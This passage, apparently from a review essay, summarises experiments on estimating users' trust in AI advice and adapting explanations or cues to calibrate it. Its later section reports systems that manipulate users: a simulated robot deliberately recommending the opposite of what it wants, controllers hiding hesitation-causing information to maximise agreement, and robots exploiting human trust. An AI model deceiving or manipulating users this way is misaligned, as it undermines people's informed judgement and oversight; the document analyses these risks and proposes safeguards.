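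| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Correct advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |

This is the best evidence that adjusting to trust can improve decisions, though the size of the effects is uncertain. A few people with persistently low trust could account for most of the low-trust cases. In the per-person analysis, most groups had fewer than ten people with enough low-trust or high-trust cases to measure misuse or disuse. An explanation can also change later trust ratings, so the cases that count as low-trust in one group may differ from those in the other.

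The supporting explanation also came with a compulsory 15-second wait. The wait could explain part of the benefit, although the 10-second "thinking" message did not help people whose trust was low.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to replace the ratings with estimates of trust based on the history of the interaction, using, for example, the system's accuracy over the last five cases. They tested five methods on new participants, and the estimates correlated with the reported ratings at between 0.25 and 0.51. None detected low or high trust well, with F1 scores of 0.5 or less. Their successful experiments therefore depended on people rating their trust after every case. In a check on the science task, asking for ratings made little difference to how people used the advice, but operators may not accept being asked all day.

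### Telling people that their trust is misplaced

General reminders seem to help less. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, messages telling people with inappropriate trust to check the display neither made them use the advice more accurately nor increased the benefit of the high-transparency screen.

The messages may have failed because they contained nothing about the specific case. A counter-explanation gives the operator a specific reason to doubt the answer, whereas an operator told to check carefully still has to find the missing rain symbol. A forced wait did reduce misuse even though it adds no information either, but a locked button is harder to ignore than a message.

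A cue can also work if it appears only when the automation is the worse option. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), 116 people inspected roads for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, they chose between automatic inspection and judging the image themselves. Automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather, when the researchers expected people to be right more than 75% of the time.

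The system counted a choice as overtrust if someone picked automatic inspection when their own judgement would probably have been better. If they had also done this at either of the two previous checkpoints, the system gave a cue. Depending on the group, the cue was a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a message that the choice might not be a good idea, or a drone with cartoon eyes.

A gauge showed the reliability of the automatic inspection throughout, but participants without cues kept relying on the inspection in bad weather. Cues changed people's choices, and one of the cue groups had a significantly higher d′ than the group without cues. A well-timed signal can therefore change choices that a permanent display does not. But the experimenters had set the drone's reliability themselves, so the system always had the information it needed to time the cue.

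In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) tested a tool that displays the gap between a user's trust in a chatbot and the chatbot's trustworthiness. Fifteen people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks. The screen showed estimates of the user's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness, both from 0 to 1, and a warning if the two were too far apart. The trust estimate was based mostly on whether the user accepted or rejected each answer, and less on ratings.

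The tool recorded 144 steps, and most of its findings concern its own faults. Its estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness started at 0.925, the language model's score on a general knowledge test, while its estimates of users' trust, taken from a questionnaire, started at 0.66 on average. The tool therefore diagnosed too little trust at the start of all 15 sessions, before anyone had used the chatbot.

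Timing caused a similar problem. In one legal session, a researcher secretly put a flaw into an answer, and the estimate of trustworthiness fell to 0.49 while the estimate of the participant's trust stayed at 0.88. The tool recorded large overtrust, but the participant had not yet seen the flawed answer. After they saw it, the estimate of their trust dropped to 0.65.

When the tool detected overtrust and showed only a warning, its estimate of the user's trust stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps. Correcting the chatbot's answer during overtrust narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness on all six steps where the researchers tried it, but mainly because the tool counts a correction as evidence that the chatbot is trustworthy. Explanations that added background narrowed the gap on only one of four steps. They usually raised the user's trust, which makes overtrust worse.

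Ding and colleagues present the test as a way to find faults in the design, not as evidence about users, for which the sample is much too small. A hidden researcher also decided what counted as evidence about the chatbot. The study does show that a gap that looks precise can easily result from how a tool measures the two things it compares.

### What agreement reveals about trust

Agreeing with advice is an ambiguous sign of trust, because people often reach the same answer by themselves. Suppose an operator works out every mission without looking at the Recommender's advice and is right 85% of the time, while the Recommender is right 75% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two will agree on about 68% of missions (0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25). A controller that treats agreement as trust would then estimate high trust on about two thirds of missions, although the operator never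 used the advice.

The armour task has the same problem. A cautious participant who wears heavy armour in every building agrees with every heavy-armour recommendation and rejects every light-armour one. The controller's estimate of trust would rise and fall with the robot's advice, although the participant's attitude never changed. Given the penalties, heavy armour was the better choice, and people could have chosen it without trusting the robot. Akash and colleagues instead interpret people's readiness to accept heavy armour as overtrust in a robot that is right only 70% of the time.

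Response time is ambiguous too. A quick answer may come from an easy decision or from someone who has stopped checking, and a slow one may come from overload or careful work.

If a controller only has to predict whether people will agree with the system, it can treat "high trust" as a label for the state in which they usually do. But the help an operator needs depends on why they agree. An operator who agrees without looking might need a counter-explanation, while one who agrees after checking needs no help.

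The system can separate these cases with better evidence. If operators answer before seeing the advice, the system can record when they switch to the advised answer, which shows the advice's influence better than agreement does. But asking for a first answer can increase misuse, as Spillner and colleagues found. The system could also record whether the operator opens an explanation or looks at the relevant part of the map.

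Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, propose estimating emergency workers' trust from brain activity, heart signals and eye movements instead of asking them questions. The system would then adapt its explanations, for example by shortening them for an overloaded user. They have not tested this design. Bodily signals are also ambiguous, because a racing heart may be a sign of distrust in the system or a reaction to the emergency itself.

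### When the system's reliability is unknown

Even a perfect estimate of a user's trust cannot show whether that trust is too high. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) points out that judging calibration also requires independent evidence of how well the system performs. The study had no such evidence, so it relied on people's own judgments of whether their trust matched the system's performance.

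The experiments on adaptive systems all had a source for this information. Akash and colleagues gave their controller the robot's 70% reliability and, after each building, feedback on whether the advice had been right. Okamura and Yamada controlled the weather. In *Adjust for Trust*, participants learned the correct answer after every case. That study used the same trust thresholds, 5 and 8, for every system, although a rating of 9 might be appropriate for a system that is nearly always right. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust is less of a problem when the system is much more accurate than the user.

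In the field, users and designers may rarely get such feedback, and results from past cases may not hold when conditions change. Ding and colleagues suggest that a tool should wait for enough evidence about the current task before making a diagnosis, which would at least avoid false alarms in the first minutes.

*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025) describes an image classifier paired with a second network that was trained to predict whether the classifier's label is correct. The system used this prediction and an estimate of the user's trust to decide when to ask for help. It was compared with a version that used the ordinary confidence figure. Both versions classified about 80% of the images correctly, but trust was about 40% higher and team performance about 5% higher with the learned self-assessment.

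Only eight people took part in each round. Both versions adapted to the user, so the gain is evidence for better self-assessment, not for estimating trust. The trust estimates were typically off by about two points out of 100, which compares well with the results of *Adjust for Trust*, but the program was given the classifier's true accuracy on each image. Participants also saw their previous and average ratings when they gave a new one, which probably kept the ratings steady and made them easier to predict.

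Okamura and Yamada's results are the best argument for monitoring the user, rather than only warning everyone when the system detects that its advice is doubtful. People without cues ignored a gauge that showed the drop in reliability. A system that steps in only when people overlook such information would also interrupt them less often than one that repeats it on every case.

### Raising acceptance instead of understanding

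A controller that chooses what people see can make them agree more often without helping them judge the advice. This could happen with a controller like Akash and colleagues', which in some situations chose the low transparency level because it was the most likely to keep trust high. The reward in that case favoured the right decision, since heavy armour was the safer choice. But a company that wanted its product to look popular could use the same method to maximise agreement, and the controller would learn to hide whatever made people hesitate.

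A robot can manipulate people even when its goal is sensible. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a similar search mission in which a robot recommends whether to wear protective gear. Its reward depended only on time and the person's health. In one version, the robot assumed that people who distrust it do the opposite of what it recommends, so it deliberately recommended the opposite of what it was trying to get them to do.

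Adding a reward for gaining trust, which shrank as the mission went on, corrected this behaviour without much loss in performance. The result comes entirely from simulation, and the evidence cited for reverse psychology concerns people dealing with other people. It still shows that a false model of the user can lead a system with harmless aims to select deception as its best policy. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) describes a related risk. People assume that a robot's actions reveal its goals, and a robot that accounts for this can exploit their trust to reach its own goals more efficiently.

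The explanations in *Adjust for Trust* were also selective. The researchers asked a language model to write a convincing case for whatever answer the simulated system gave, even when it was wrong. People with low trust therefore saw only arguments for the system's answer, and people with high trust saw doubts even when the system was right.

The main reply is that the participants' decisions improved, since the combined rate of misuse and disuse fell. If the explanations had only made people more or less willing to agree with the system, they should have reduced one kind of mistake and increased the other.

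Designers can also aim for reliance only when it is justified. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes a method by Fukuchi and Yamada in which the system shows its confidence if doing so would make the user more likely to rely on it and the system will probably succeed. The method needed fewer cues and still avoided overreliance and underreliance. It depends on knowing the chance of success, so it has the same weakness as the other methods when reliability is unknown.

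Designers could limit the controller in ways that do not depend on its trust estimates. They could let it choose how much to show but never change the recommendation or add false information, which would rule out the simulated robot's trick. They could also set a minimum level and give the operator a button that opens the full display at any time. For a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, even the lowest level would have to let the person overseeing the system interpret its output.

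Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the system is estimating their trust. This is fairer than adapting in secret, but an operator who knows that the fuller screen opens when the estimate is too high may take the simple screen as a sign that Plan A is safe, even though the estimate doesn't measure the rain on the route.
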